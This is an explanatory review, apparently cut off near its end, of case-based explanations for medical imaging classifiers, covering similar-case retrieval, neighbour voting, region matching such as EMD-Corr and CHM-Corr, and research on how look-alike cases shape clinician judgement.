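# Case-based explanations for medical imaging classifiers and their effect on clinician judgement

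## What a case-based explanation is and what the clinician must decide

A case-based explanation supports the output of an image classifier by showing previously labelled images that resemble the new one. Suppose a primary care physician is looking at a photograph of a mole on a patient's forearm. A classifier, software that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of diagnoses, returns "melanoma, 87%". It also shows photographs of melanomas from three earlier patients below the label. A coloured box on each photograph marks a stretch of ragged border, and a matching box marks a similar stretch on the patient's mole. The physician must then decide whether to accept the label.

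If the mole is a melanoma, accepting the AI's advice leads to a biopsy, and rejecting it may send the patient home with cancer. If the mole is a nevus, which is harmless, accepting the advice puts the patient through a needless procedure and worry. The physician has to decide without knowing which it is. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, or when the physician alone would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right, or when it would have done better than the physician. An explanation that only makes physicians agree with the AI more often will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so agreement alone is a poor measure of success. Researchers usually look for both errors in a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions.

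### What happens before the physician looks

The classifier is a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. A program adjusts these numbers until the outputs mostly agree with the known diagnoses for a collection of images, called the training set. For the dermatology experiment in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) pooled 16 datasets into 108,585 images, including 8,686 melanomas and 24,746 nevi. Their melanoma-or-nevus classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 85%, meaning that it mislabelled about 15% of images when the two diagnoses are weighted equally. The physician must notice when the classifier has mislabelled the mole on the screen.

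The 87% does not help much with that. It is a confidence score for how strongly the network favours one label over the others. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practising radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can give a high score to a wrong label, and that estimating how far to trust a prediction requires separate methods.

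Before it assigns a label, the network converts the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates. Images that the network treats alike have embeddings that are close together. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) uses a network for everyday photographs whose embeddings have 2,048 entries. To find similar cases, the software computes the embedding of the query image (the patient's image) and looks for the closest embeddings in a case library, usually the training set. The image with the closest embedding is called the nearest neighbour.

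However, the network has not been trained on what a dermatologist or a radiologist means by "similar". Two images can lie close together because the disease looks the same in both or because they share some other feature. Durak and colleagues describe chest X-ray models that recognised a collapsed lung by the drain used to treat it, and others that recognised pneumonia partly by the traces of portable X-ray machines. A search with embeddings from a model that relies on drains might well return other patients with drains.

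Such problems tend to appear under distribution shift, when the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. New patients, hospitals or scanners can cause this. Some mammography models trained on one manufacturer's images learned characteristics of that manufacturer's machines and did worse on images from other equipment. Retrieval adds another problem, because a nearest-neighbour search always returns a result. If the library has no dark-skinned patients, the search still returns a closest image for a dark-skinned patient, and the screen looks as complete as it would for anyone else.

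### What else the screen could show

Xu and colleagues compared four displays, which between them cover most of what a clinician is likely to meet.

| Display | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | The label and the confidence score | Any grounds for the label |
| Saliency map | A heatmap of the image areas that most influenced the output | What the network found in those areas |
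| Generated text | Reasons in clinical words, such as an irregular border | Any assurance that the classifier used those reasons |
| Case-based explanation | Earlier labelled images that resemble the query image | The respect in which they resemble it, unless the display marks it |

In this experiment, the text explanations came from GPT-4V, a separate model that works with both images and language. GPT-4V received the photograph, the classifier's label, whether right or wrong, and an instruction to explain the diagnosis. It had no access to the classifier's workings, so its explanations justified the label without showing how the classifier had reached it.

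Saliency maps may not reflect what a classifier has learned, even though they come from the classifier itself. Durak and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones. Several popular saliency methods still produced similar heatmaps, which apparently depended more on edges and textures in the image than on anything the network had learned.

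In the dermatology experiment, every similar image carried the label that the classifier had predicted. If the classifier called the forearm mole a melanoma, all three similar images would show melanomas, whether or not the mole was one. The matching labels therefore give the physician no new information. Only the closeness of the resemblance can do that, and the physician must judge it by eye.

### Whole cases, matched regions and prototypes

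Case-based explanations come in three forms. The simplest is a row of similar cases, shown whole and unmarked, which leaves the reader to work out what they have in common. Xu and colleagues, for example, retrieved three cases for each query image, two from patients with the same skin tone and one from a patient with the opposite tone. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) had already noted in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that the nearest neighbour alone has shortcomings as an explanation, and that its relevance may not be clear to the user.

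Region matching deals with the problem by pairing patches of the query image with similar patches of a retrieved image and marking the pairs. In a non-medical example from Nguyen and colleagues, a classifier that compared whole images labelled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as "parachute" because the closest training images were parachute scenes with the same clouds and blue sky. A classifier that compared patches matched the animal's body to other ibexes and labelled it correctly. With the matching patches marked, a reader can at least see whether a resemblance lies in the animal or the background. A radiologist might similarly see whether it lies in the lung or in the drain.

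A prototype-based model learns a set of reference patterns, called prototypes, for each diagnosis during training. It labels a new image according to how closely parts of that image resemble these prototypes. The explanation takes the form "this region resembles this prototype, which is associated with malignancy". A prototype is a list of numbers, so the display usually substitutes the training-image patch closest to it.

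These designs also differ in whether the cases influenced the prediction. In the dermatology experiment, the software looked up similar images after the classifier had chosen its label, so the images had no effect on that label. The patch-comparing classifiers of Nguyen and colleagues take their label from a vote among the 20 closest training images and display up to five of the images that voted for it. Durak and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows what produced the prediction, from plausibility, the degree to which it fits what a clinician would expect. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, because a reader cannot tell them from faithful ones by looking.

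### Why similar cases might help

Doctors already diagnose this way. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on how physicians recognise a disease quickly, and describes them as matching the patient to a particular earlier patient or to a blend of several who had the same disease. *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) tested the idea in three experiments on skin disorders. Residents and general practitioners diagnosed a disorder more easily after seeing a similar case of it than after seeing a dissimilar one, so the similarity itself helped, beyond reminding them that the disorder exists. The effect was still present two weeks later. A review of this line of research, *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* (1997), attributes about 30% of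 dermatological diagnosis to similarity to a specific earlier example.

A physician can remember only their own patients, and a case library could add tens of thousands more with checked diagnoses. Radiologists seem open to the idea. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents. Fifteen of the 46 said that examples of similar patients help their decisions in most cases, and another 18 said they sometimes do.

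The other hope is that the examples will help physicians catch the model's errors. If the three melanomas look nothing like the mole on the forearm, the physician has a reason to doubt the label. A score of "87%" alone would not provide one. This depends on people examining the explanation when they disagree with the model, and in the same survey 16 residents and 10 senior radiologists said they would do so. Only three respondents said they would not trust the model's diagnosis at all. The survey answers may not match what physicians do when they are busy.

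### Why they might mislead

The same habit of mind also produces mistakes. Hatala and colleagues (1999), in *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation*, gave 27 family medicine residents and 41 medical students a set of heart tracings to learn from, each with a short story about the patient. The test tracings had different correct diagnoses, but some came with a story that resembled an earlier one. Residents got 46% of the test tracings right when the story did not resemble an earlier one and 23% when it did. Caddick and colleagues explain that the shared details were irrelevant, such as the patient's job. The students did equally well either way, so the residents' slightly greater experience did not protect them.

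That experiment is indirect evidence about a screen that shows look-alike images, because the cases resembled each other in the story rather than the tracing, and the misleading case came from memory, not from an AI. But research on skin images suggests a similar effect. *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance* (Allen, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) found that the particular examples people saw while learning diagnostic rules had a substantial biasing effect on their accuracy. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) concluded that errors in dermatology, including those made by experts, were consistent with people unintentionally confusing a case with similar earlier examples.

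A suggestion of disease can also change what a reader sees. According to *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, readers saw about 50% more features on X-ray films when the attached history pointed to disease, on normal films as well as abnormal ones. Showing a clinician three melanomas beside a harmless mole might likewise lead them to see its slightly uneven edge as an "irregular border".

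That would make poor matches less useful for exposing errors, since the reader judges the match after seeing the label. Skill also affects how people judge a match. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, people without medical training rated how alike skin lesions looked before and after learning to sort them into ten categories, and the training changed which lesions looked alike to them. A mismatch that is obvious to a dermatologist may therefore be missed by the physician who most needs the help. Telling people to think harder may not fix this either. Brooks and colleagues had some participants give a quick first impression and others argue for alternative diagnoses before choosing, and the similar case influenced both groups about equally.

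So a look-alike helps when it has the same disease as the patient and harms when it does not. If a display shows only cases with the predicted label, the look-alikes have the patient's disease exactly when the classifier is right, which is what the physician is trying to find out.

### How radiologists convince each other

Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, took another approach to what a good explanation would contain. They observed seven radiologists and six residents explaining 12 chest X-rays to other practitioners, and broke the explanations into parts. The speaker points to a region and gives the radiological name for what is there, such as an "opacity". From this finding the speaker infers an impression, meaning a likely diagnosis, then fits it to the patient's circumstances and proposes a next step. In their simplified example, the speaker identifies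 a hazy blob as a ground-glass opacity, says it suggests an infection, perhaps COVID given the pandemic, and proposes a follow-up CT scan. Speakers hedge at every stage and can raise alternatives at any point.

They do not list presenting a past case among the parts. With only 13 participants, this does not prove that radiologists never do it, but it is consistent with the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, in which 44 of the 46 respondents said they explain a diagnosis to colleagues by its important imaging features. Radiologists appear to use similar cases to reach a diagnosis, then justify it by pointing to imaging features.

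The kind of support clinicians want may also depend on their role. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) worked with physicians to design *CheXplain*, a chest X-ray interface. They distinguished explanations, which draw on the image itself, from justifications, which draw on outside sources such as other patients' images. Radiologists wanted more explanation, while referring physicians, who act on the radiologist's reading, cared more about justification. The physician assessing the mole is probably closer to the referring physicians.

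Unlike a radiologist arguing for a diagnosis, a display with matched regions shows where the images correspond and gives a diagnosis without naming the finding or explaining why it suggests that disease. Xie and colleagues identified how to tell physicians in what respect two images are radiographically alike or unlike as an unsolved problem. When every retrieved case has the predicted label, the display also leaves out alternative diagnoses. The physician can see three melanomas with a ragged border like the one on the patient's forearm, but not how often a harmless mole has the same border.

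## Finding the most similar training cases

Retrieval begins long before anyone photographs the patient's mole. The software passes every image in the case library through the network once and stores each embedding next to its diagnosis. It later compares the query image's embedding with all the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine distance. For a query embedding *q* and a library embedding *x*, it is

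$$d(q, x) = 1 - \frac{q \cdot x}{\|q\| \, \|x\|}$$

Here *q · x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖*q*‖, the length of *q*, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If *q* is (3, 4) and *x* is (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If *x* is (6, 8), the distance is 0 because *x* points in the same direction as *q*, and length doesn't affect the distance.

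The software then ranks the library by distance and keeps the *k* closest images. The designer chooses *k*. Nguyen and colleagues tried 10, 20, 50 and 100 on everyday photographs and found that 20 worked best. The software, a *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier, predicts the most common label among the *k* images and uses the share of images with that label as its confidence score.

In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) describe a search engine that speeds up searches of very large archives by grouping the stored embeddings into clusters and searching only those near the query. They accept that this may miss the mathematically closest case because a pathologist needs a set of very similar cases rather than the single closest one.

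### Neighbours that vote and neighbours fetched afterwards

Some classifiers make a prediction by combining the labels of the most similar training cases, so removing those cases from the library could change the prediction. *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026* (2026) describes a radiology system of this kind, which finds the 50 training images nearest to a new image and pools their medical terms to predict which terms apply to it.

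In the other design, which Xu and colleagues used, the search runs only after a classifier has chosen the label. *Towards Scalable Diagnostic-Driven Whole-Slide Image Retrieval for Pathology Archives* (Liu, Wally and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for microscope slides. The last layer of the network predicts a diagnosis from the query slide's embedding. The software ranks the archive by cosine similarity, then discards every slide whose stored label differs from that prediction, so the remaining cases always agree with the classifier. The stored labels are the network's own predictions, not pathologists' diagnoses, so a slide can pass the filter because the network gave it and the query slide the same wrong diagnosis.

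Liu and colleagues intended the filter to improve archive search, and it did so slightly. On a task with seven breast tissue diagnoses, the share of retrieved slides with the same diagnosis as the query rose from 41.4% to 44.0%. The share reached 52.9% when they gave the filter the query's true diagnosis instead of the predicted one, so most of the possible gain depended on already knowing the diagnosis.

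A system can retrieve similar training images after a classifier has chosen a label, or it can choose the label by a vote among those images. Both designs can display a label, a percentage and a row of similar images, and their labels often agree because both can use the same embeddings. But the classifier's last layer applies one rule learned from the whole training set, whereas the vote depends only on the nearest images. When the labels differ, images retrieved afterwards do not show how the classifier reached its label.

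### Twelve malignant neighbours and eight benign ones

Suppose the library contains only melanomas and nevi, and the 20 images nearest to the mole on the patient's forearm are 12 melanomas and 8 nevi. The vote labels the mole a melanoma. Following the rule that Nguyen and colleagues used, the interface shows the five nearest images with that label.

The physician learns that the network places at least five melanomas from the library near this mole, and can judge by eye how closely they resemble it. The screen doesn't show the eight harmless moles or their ranks. These could be the eight closest matches in the whole library, which would put the five melanomas shown at ninth to thirteenth. The screen would look much the same for a mole whose 20 neighbours were all melanomas.

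Nguyen and colleagues displayed the share of the vote as a percentage, to match the format of an ordinary classifier's confidence score. A physician who sees "60%" can't tell that eight cases had the opposite diagnosis, but could if the display read "Melanoma 12, nevus 8". Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, recommend looking at the labels of the nearest training cases, because mixed labels mean that the case is ambiguous and may need a pathologist's review.

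The count also depends on what the library contains, so finding 12 melanomas among the 20 retrieved images does not mean that the patient has a 60% chance of melanoma. The dermatology training set that Xu and colleagues assembled has almost three nevi for every melanoma, so 20 images drawn at random from those two groups would include about five melanomas. Finding 12 implies that an image like this one is roughly four times as common among the melanomas as among the nevi. If only one in 50 of the moles that the physician examines is a melanoma, the probability for this patient is about 8%, assuming that the clinic's melanomas and nevi look like those in the library. A probability of 8% may still justify a biopsy.

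The count of each label among the nearest images matters even more when the software retrieves those images after a separate classifier has made its prediction. Suppose the classifier returns "melanoma, 87%", but the 20 nearest images are 3 melanomas and 17 nevi. Software that filters by the predicted label will go further down the ranking until it has five melanomas to show, and the physician won't see that a vote among the 20 would have labelled the mole a nevus. Displaying "melanoma 3, nevus 17" would reveal the conflict. The count would not be a fully independent second opinion, since a poor embedding can cause errors in both the classifier and the vote, but it would be a better warning than five melanomas selected to match the prediction.

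### What the embedding treats as similar

Scans with nearby embeddings may show different diseases, as the example of the chest drains suggested. The cosine formula adds up contributions from every entry in the embedding, whether or not they relate to disease. Two chest scans share ribs, lungs, a heart and a camera angle, and an enlarged lymph node may change very little of the embedding. Scans of two patients with the same build but different diseases can therefore be closer together than scans of two patients with the same disease.

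Searching CT scans by whole-image similarity can find the right part of the body but the wrong disease. In *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for a case similar to that of a patient with a swollen left kidney and ureter, and the search returned a patient with kidney cysts. Another search, based on a patient with enlarged lymph nodes in the chest, returned one with an aortic aneurysm and no reported enlarged nodes there. Denner, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval in Radiology*, similarly found that retrieval across 1.6 million images worked better for anatomical categories than for diseases.

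Whole-image embeddings are especially likely to lose small signs of disease. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, added tiny marks to chest X-rays and tested whether a simple classifier could tell marked images from clean ones using only the embedding. The embeddings came from five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many images for general use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.51 or less for 76 of the 90 combinations of model, mark and dataset. A network trained specifically to find the marks scored between 0.93 and 0.99, so they were visible in the images.

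Real lesions are usually larger than those marks, and the embeddings captured many of them. The embeddings were less reliable for small lesions than for large ones of the same type, with a gap of up to 0.24 on the same scale. Muthyala and colleagues tested classification, not retrieval, but a search can hardly rank cases by a nodule that the embedding barely captures. The embeddings of individual patches kept much more of this detail, which is one argument for comparing images patch by patch.

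Similarity can also reflect image quality more than disease. A slide with too much pink dye may resemble other overstained slides more than slides with the same cancer, and differences between scanners can have the same effect.

### SMILY and searches that the reader can steer

No fixed measure of similarity will suit every question, because a pathologist may care about the glands at one moment and the inflammation around them the next. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, responded by letting pathologists change the search themselves. Their prototype at Google, SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), found similar tissue images from earlier patients and showed them with their diagnoses. It made no prediction of its own. It used a general-purpose network and left that network unchanged, altering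 only the point in the embedding space from which the search started. There were three ways to do this:

- **By region.** The pathologist cropped part of the image, such as one gland, and the crop became the new query.
- **By example.** The pathologist marked useful search results. SMILY averaged their embeddings and searched from the average, ignoring the original image.
- **By concept.** The pathologist moved a slider to get more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands.

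The sliders worked because a direction in the embedding space can correspond to a visual feature. Two pathologists labelled the features present in 100 images. For each feature, a simple classifier found the boundary that best separated the embeddings of images with and without it. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, *V*, represented more of the feature. Setting the slider to +0.5 replaced the query *q* with *q* + 0.5*V*, and SMILY searched for neighbours of the new point. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set.

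The controls mostly worked as intended. Pathologists who did not know which results had been refined used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly the desired feature appeared. The average rating rose from 2.8 to 5.3 with cropping, from 2.8 to 4.6 with examples and from 2.6 to 5.4 with sliders. Some results were odd. For example, the fused-glands slider at its maximum setting sometimes returned harmless connective tissue whose small dots looked like heavily fused glands.

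Cai and colleagues then asked 12 pathologists to assess six prostate images that had previously received conflicting diagnoses. Each pathologist used SMILY for three images and a conventional ranked list of similar images for the other three. They rated the examples they found with SMILY as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7), rated the tool itself as more capable (6 against 4.7), and reported slightly less effort. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly, but the study was too small to detect a modest difference. It therefore does not show whether the pathologists' greater trust in SMILY was justified.

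Their comments explain some of the appeal. One pathologist called an irrelevant match "sort of a red herring". When SMILY kept returning a diagnosis that another had not considered, the pathologist wondered who was mistaken. The controls let users check, for example by cropping out a suspicious area and searching again. But users could also keep adjusting the search until the results agreed with their first guess. Some participants were reassured when more matches fell in their preferred category, and Cai and colleagues warned that this could lead to confirmation bias.

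Newer systems build the steering into the network. *RadIR* (2025) retrieves radiology images according to a named anatomical structure. MedReCo, built by Zhang and colleagues, also accepts a named finding or disease. They tested it on six groups of conditions that are easy to confuse, such as a swollen kidney and a kidney cyst. In all six groups, its first result matched the named condition more often than the first result from the best whole-image search, by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The reader still has to name the finding, so this helps most when they already suspect the right one.

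*Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales* presents HERE, which takes a region of a slide as its query and searches 21.2 terabytes of tumour slides. Pathologists who did not know which tool had produced each result scored HERE above existing search tools.

### How accurate retrieval is on familiar data

Published retrieval scores can measure different things. Roesel and colleagues tested their search engine on 137 salivary gland tumours of 12 types, with a pathologist choosing the region to search. With the best foundation model, the first result had the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time, averaged across tumour types. At least one of the first five results had the correct diagnosis 81.3% of the time. The second figure counts a search as a success even if the other four results are wrong, though a vote among the five would then probably give the wrong label. *ALICE*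 (2026), which presents another pathology foundation model, reports the two kinds of score separately.

Retrieved cases are also less likely to share the patient's diagnosis when there are more possible diagnoses. In the system that Liu and colleagues built, 89.9% of the top five slides had the query's diagnosis when the choice was between tumour and normal tissue. This fell to 71.0% with three categories and 46.8% with seven. With seven categories, more than half of the "similar cases" therefore had a different diagnosis from the patient, even though the test slides came from the same collection as the training slides.

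These 2026 papers compare retrieval systems with one another. Denner and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how retrieval compares with ordinary classifiers, because they used the same embeddings for both. The radiology scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number from 0 to 1. BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million captioned biomedical images, and CLIP on 400 million captioned general images.

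| Test | Neighbours vote | Ordinary classifier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, accuracy | 74.8% | 76.1% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Bird species, accuracy | 85.5% | 85.8% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Radiology, every image counts equally, BiomedCLIP | 0.667 | 0.651 | Denner and colleagues |
| Radiology, every image counts equally, CLIP | 0.648 | 0.674 | Denner and colleagues |
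| Radiology, every category counts equally, BiomedCLIP | 0.231 | 0.232 | Denner and colleagues |
| Radiology, every category counts equally, CLIP | 0.221 | 0.278 | Denner and colleagues |

The vote scores close to the ordinary classifier in most rows and slightly higher in one. Both score poorly when rare categories count as much as common ones. Denner and colleagues found that retrieval was better for categories with more images in the library, though the benefit levelled off at around 1,000 images per category.

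This conflicts somewhat with one of the main arguments for retrieval, that it should suit rare diseases. Roesel and colleagues argue that a classifier needs many labelled examples to learn a disease, whereas a search needs only one good match. Their results partly support this. Three of their tumour types had only two cases each, so a search using one case had only the other to find. All four models they tested ranked that other case first for melanoma and carcinoid tumour, but none did for basal cell adenocarcinoma. Retrieval probably works better for rare diseases that look unlike everything else in the library than for those that resemble a common one.

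For common diagnoses, at least, developers seem to lose little accuracy when they classify an image by the labels of its most similar training cases. That weakens the argument for retrieving those cases only after another method has chosen the label, when they can only illustrate it.

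## Matching regions between the query and the retrieved cases

Region matching adds a step to whole-image retrieval. After the search finds the closest images, the software compares each one with the query image patch by patch.

Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers that work this way, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. They tested both on everyday photographs and pictures of birds, not medical images, but worked out the method in more detail than most medical papers do.

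### From 50 candidates to one label

Both classifiers follow the same steps:

1. The software ranks the library by the distance between whole-image embeddings and keeps the 50 nearest images.
2. It divides the query image and each candidate into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. Each of the 49 patches has its own embedding.
3. It pairs patches of the query with patches of the candidate, scores the candidate on only five pairs, and re-ranks the 50 candidates by that score.
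4. It predicts the most common label among the new top 20.
5. It displays up to five of the top 20 images that have the predicted label, and marks the five pairs on each.

The marked pairs therefore affect the prediction only by reordering the shortlist, and they don't explain how an image got onto it. Suppose the library contains only melanomas and nevi, and 41 of the 50 shortlisted images are nevi. Even if all nine melanomas rank first, nevi fill the other 11 places in the top 20, so the label is "nevus". If the whole-image search finds no melanomas, patch matching can't add one. Nguyen and colleagues also tried shortlists of 100 and 200 images, but 50 worked best.

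### EMD-Corr and the cheapest way to move weight

EMD-Corr takes its name from the Earth Mover's Distance. Each patch of the query has a weight, like a pile of earth, and each patch of the candidate has a weight, like a hole of a fixed size. The weights add up to 1 in each image. Moving earth from query patch *i* to candidate patch *j* costs *d<sub>ij</sub>* per unit, where *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the cosine distance between their embeddings. The Earth Mover's Distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that empties every pile and fills every hole:

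$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{f} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} d_{ij}\, f_{ij}$$

Here *f<sub>ij</sub>* is the flow, the amount moved from *i* to *j*. Suppose each image has only two patches, one showing the mole's border and the other plain skin. The weights are in brackets, and the table gives the cost of moving one unit.

| | Candidate's border (0.6) | Candidate's skin (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Query's border (0.7) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
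| Query's skin (0.3) | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The optimal plan moves as much weight as possible between patches that look alike. The candidate's border can take 0.6 of the query's border weight, which adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the total. The remaining 0.1 must go to the candidate's skin, which adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The query's skin weight all goes to the candidate's skin, which adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The total is 0.20, compared with 0.62 for the worst plan.

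Two real images have 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible pairs of regions. According to the appendix by Nguyen and colleagues, EMD-Corr finds a good plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard method, then keeps the five pairs with the largest flows. The score is the sum of distance times flow over those five pairs alone, and a lower score means a better match.

Dropping the other pairs changes what the score measures. If the example kept only its two largest flows, the score would be 0.12 and would no longer count the border weight that had no good match. Similarly, the five best-supported pairs could leave out a patch of blue-grey colour that the mole has and the candidate lacks. The physician would then see five good matches but not the difference.

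### CHM-Corr finds the pairs first

EMD-Corr measures the distance between all possible pairs of patches and then works out which ones correspond. CHM-Corr finds the corresponding patches first and then measures the distances between them. It uses a second network, Convolutional Hough Matching, which finds corresponding points in two photographs. For the centre of each of the 49 query patches, this network returns one matching location in the candidate.

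The network chooses these locations by layout as well as appearance. It compares features across the two images and scores a match higher when other matches imply the same shift and the same change of size. If most of the query's patches match patches slightly further to the left in the candidate, a lone match on the far right gets little support from the others. EMD-Corr has no such check on layout, and it can split a patch's weight among several partners.

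After pairing the patches, CHM-Corr discards query patches that have little in common with the candidate as a whole, computes the cosine similarity of the remaining pairs, and scores the candidate on the five highest similarities.

The extra network makes CHM-Corr slower. On one graphics processor, re-ranking took about 11 seconds per everyday photograph, compared with about 2 seconds for EMD-Corr. A physician would probably find either delay acceptable. CHM-Corr may also be harder to adapt to medical images, because its matching network was trained on photographs of everyday objects and might need retraining, whereas EMD-Corr can use the patch embeddings of any suitable network.

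### Why five pairs, and how patches get their weight

Nguyen and colleagues chose five pairs per image mainly to suit the reader. In preliminary tests, three pairs gave people too little information, while 9, 16 or 25 made the display too dense to interpret. With five images, the reader still has 25 pairs to check.

EMD-Corr scores the candidates on only the five pairs it displays. Scoring them on every pair while displaying only five would have hidden most of the evidence behind the ranking. Using five pairs made little difference to accuracy. EMD-Corr labelled 74.9% of everyday photographs correctly with five pairs and 74.6% with all 2,401. For birds, it labelled 85.0% correctly with five pairs and 85.4% with all of them.

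The patch weights mattered more. Both classifiers score a patch by how closely it resembles the other image as a whole. EMD-Corr uses these scores as weights for the patches in both images, while CHM-Corr keeps only the query patches that score above 0.55. Giving every patch equal weight lowered EMD-Corr's accuracy on birds from 85.0% to 79.7%, but lowered its accuracy on everyday photographs by only half a percentage point.

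### How matching can leave out the background

The whole-image embedding in these experiments is the average of the 49 patch embeddings. If the ibex mentioned earlier fills five patches and blue sky fills the other 44, the animal contributes about a tenth of the average, so it isn't surprising that the nearest images showed parachutes. A score based on five patch pairs, however, can come entirely from the animal.

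In another example, a photograph of a hen included a printed pattern designed to make networks classify the image as a toaster. The whole-image vote returned "toaster". EMD-Corr ignored the pattern and matched the hen's head and neck to those of other hens. A ruler or pen mark beside a mole might cause a similar error in a whole-image search, which patch matching could also avoid.

But neither classifier has a rule for telling the animal from its surroundings. A query patch gets more weight if it resembles the candidate, so when the candidate is mostly sky, sky patches in the query may well get more weight. Some of the marked pairs in the bird examples lay on the background.

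Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version of CHM-Corr that had to use body parts marked by people, such as the beak and the tail. On birds, it scored 81.5% with five parts and 82.3% with 15, compared with 83.3% for the version that chose its own patches. They conclude that the automatically chosen patches are more important than the expert-defined ones. That may be right for accuracy, but some of the advantage could come from patches that show the background, since certain birds usually appear against water. A visible drain could give a similar advantage in chest X-rays.

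### Accuracy on familiar images

The table gives the percentage of correct labels on images of the same kind as the training images. ResNet-50 is an ordinary classifier that uses the same embeddings, and ImageNet is a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Test | ResNet-50 | Whole-image neighbours | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
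| ImageNet with corrected labels | 83.04 | 82.05 | 82.32 | 81.97 |
| 200 bird species | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |

EMD-Corr was about one percentage point less accurate than ResNet-50, and CHM-Corr was between one and two and a half points less accurate. Compared with the plain vote, EMD-Corr was slightly better on everyday photographs and slightly worse on birds. On familiar kinds of images, then, the reason to use region matching is what it lets the reader see, not its accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found accuracy gains on unfamiliar kinds of images, and in their human study the marked pairs helped lay participants reject wrong bird labels.

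The bird figures above come from a network trained on wildlife photographs, but results from a general-purpose network may matter more for hospitals. With a network trained only on ImageNet, the plain vote got 54.7% of the birds right, EMD-Corr got 60.3% and CHM-Corr got 53.7%. Comparing patches by Earth Mover's Distance may therefore help most when the embedding is a poor fit for the task, as a general-purpose network's often is for a medical speciality.

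### Small lesions in large patches

A 7 by 7 grid is coarse for radiology. ResNet-50 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each patch is 32 pixels wide, or about 146 pixels on an original chest X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Muthyala and colleagues report the median size of the boxes that radiologists drew around three kinds of lesion on such X-rays, which lets us calculate how much of a patch each would fill.

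| Lesion | Median box on the X-ray | Share of one patch | Width after shrinking to 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 28 × 28 pixels | 4% | 6 pixels |
| Nodule | 45 × 45 pixels | 9% | 10 pixels |
| Mass | 147 × 147 pixels | about 100% | 32 pixels |

A typical nodule therefore fills only about a tenth of the patch that contains it. Two such patches might match because both contain the same stretch of rib, which is the ibex problem on a smaller scale. The box would still surround the nodule, so the reader could easily assume that the nodule caused the match.

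Smaller patches and higher-resolution images should make regions easier to match. *Impact of Input Resolution in Mammographic Mass Detection* (2026) tested nine detection models on a mammogram with two small neighbouring masses. One model found both masses at 512 by 416 pixels, and seven did at 1600 by 1280. Small masses remained the hardest to detect at every resolution.

A finer grid also requires many more comparisons. *CAST* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides medical images into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, which would make a typical nodule about three patches wide. Comparing every patch of one image with every patch of another would then involve 16.8 million pairs instead of 2,401. Five pairs of such small boxes would cover very little of the image.

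Muthyala and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the patch embeddings from inside the box that radiologists had drawn around a real lesion. It scored at least 0.899 for every model and lesion type, where 0.5 is chance. But a region-matching system doesn't start with such a box, so it has to find the lesion itself or have the reader mark it.

### Tissue that looks alike, and left-right symmetry

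Jiang and colleagues compared similarity maps for everyday photographs and medical images. In the photographs, where an object such as an ibex looks very different from the sky behind it, the patches resembling a marked object mostly belonged to that object. In the medical images, where neighbouring structures such as abdominal organs can look alike, those structures gave similar responses, so patches from the wrong structure could outrank patches from the right one.

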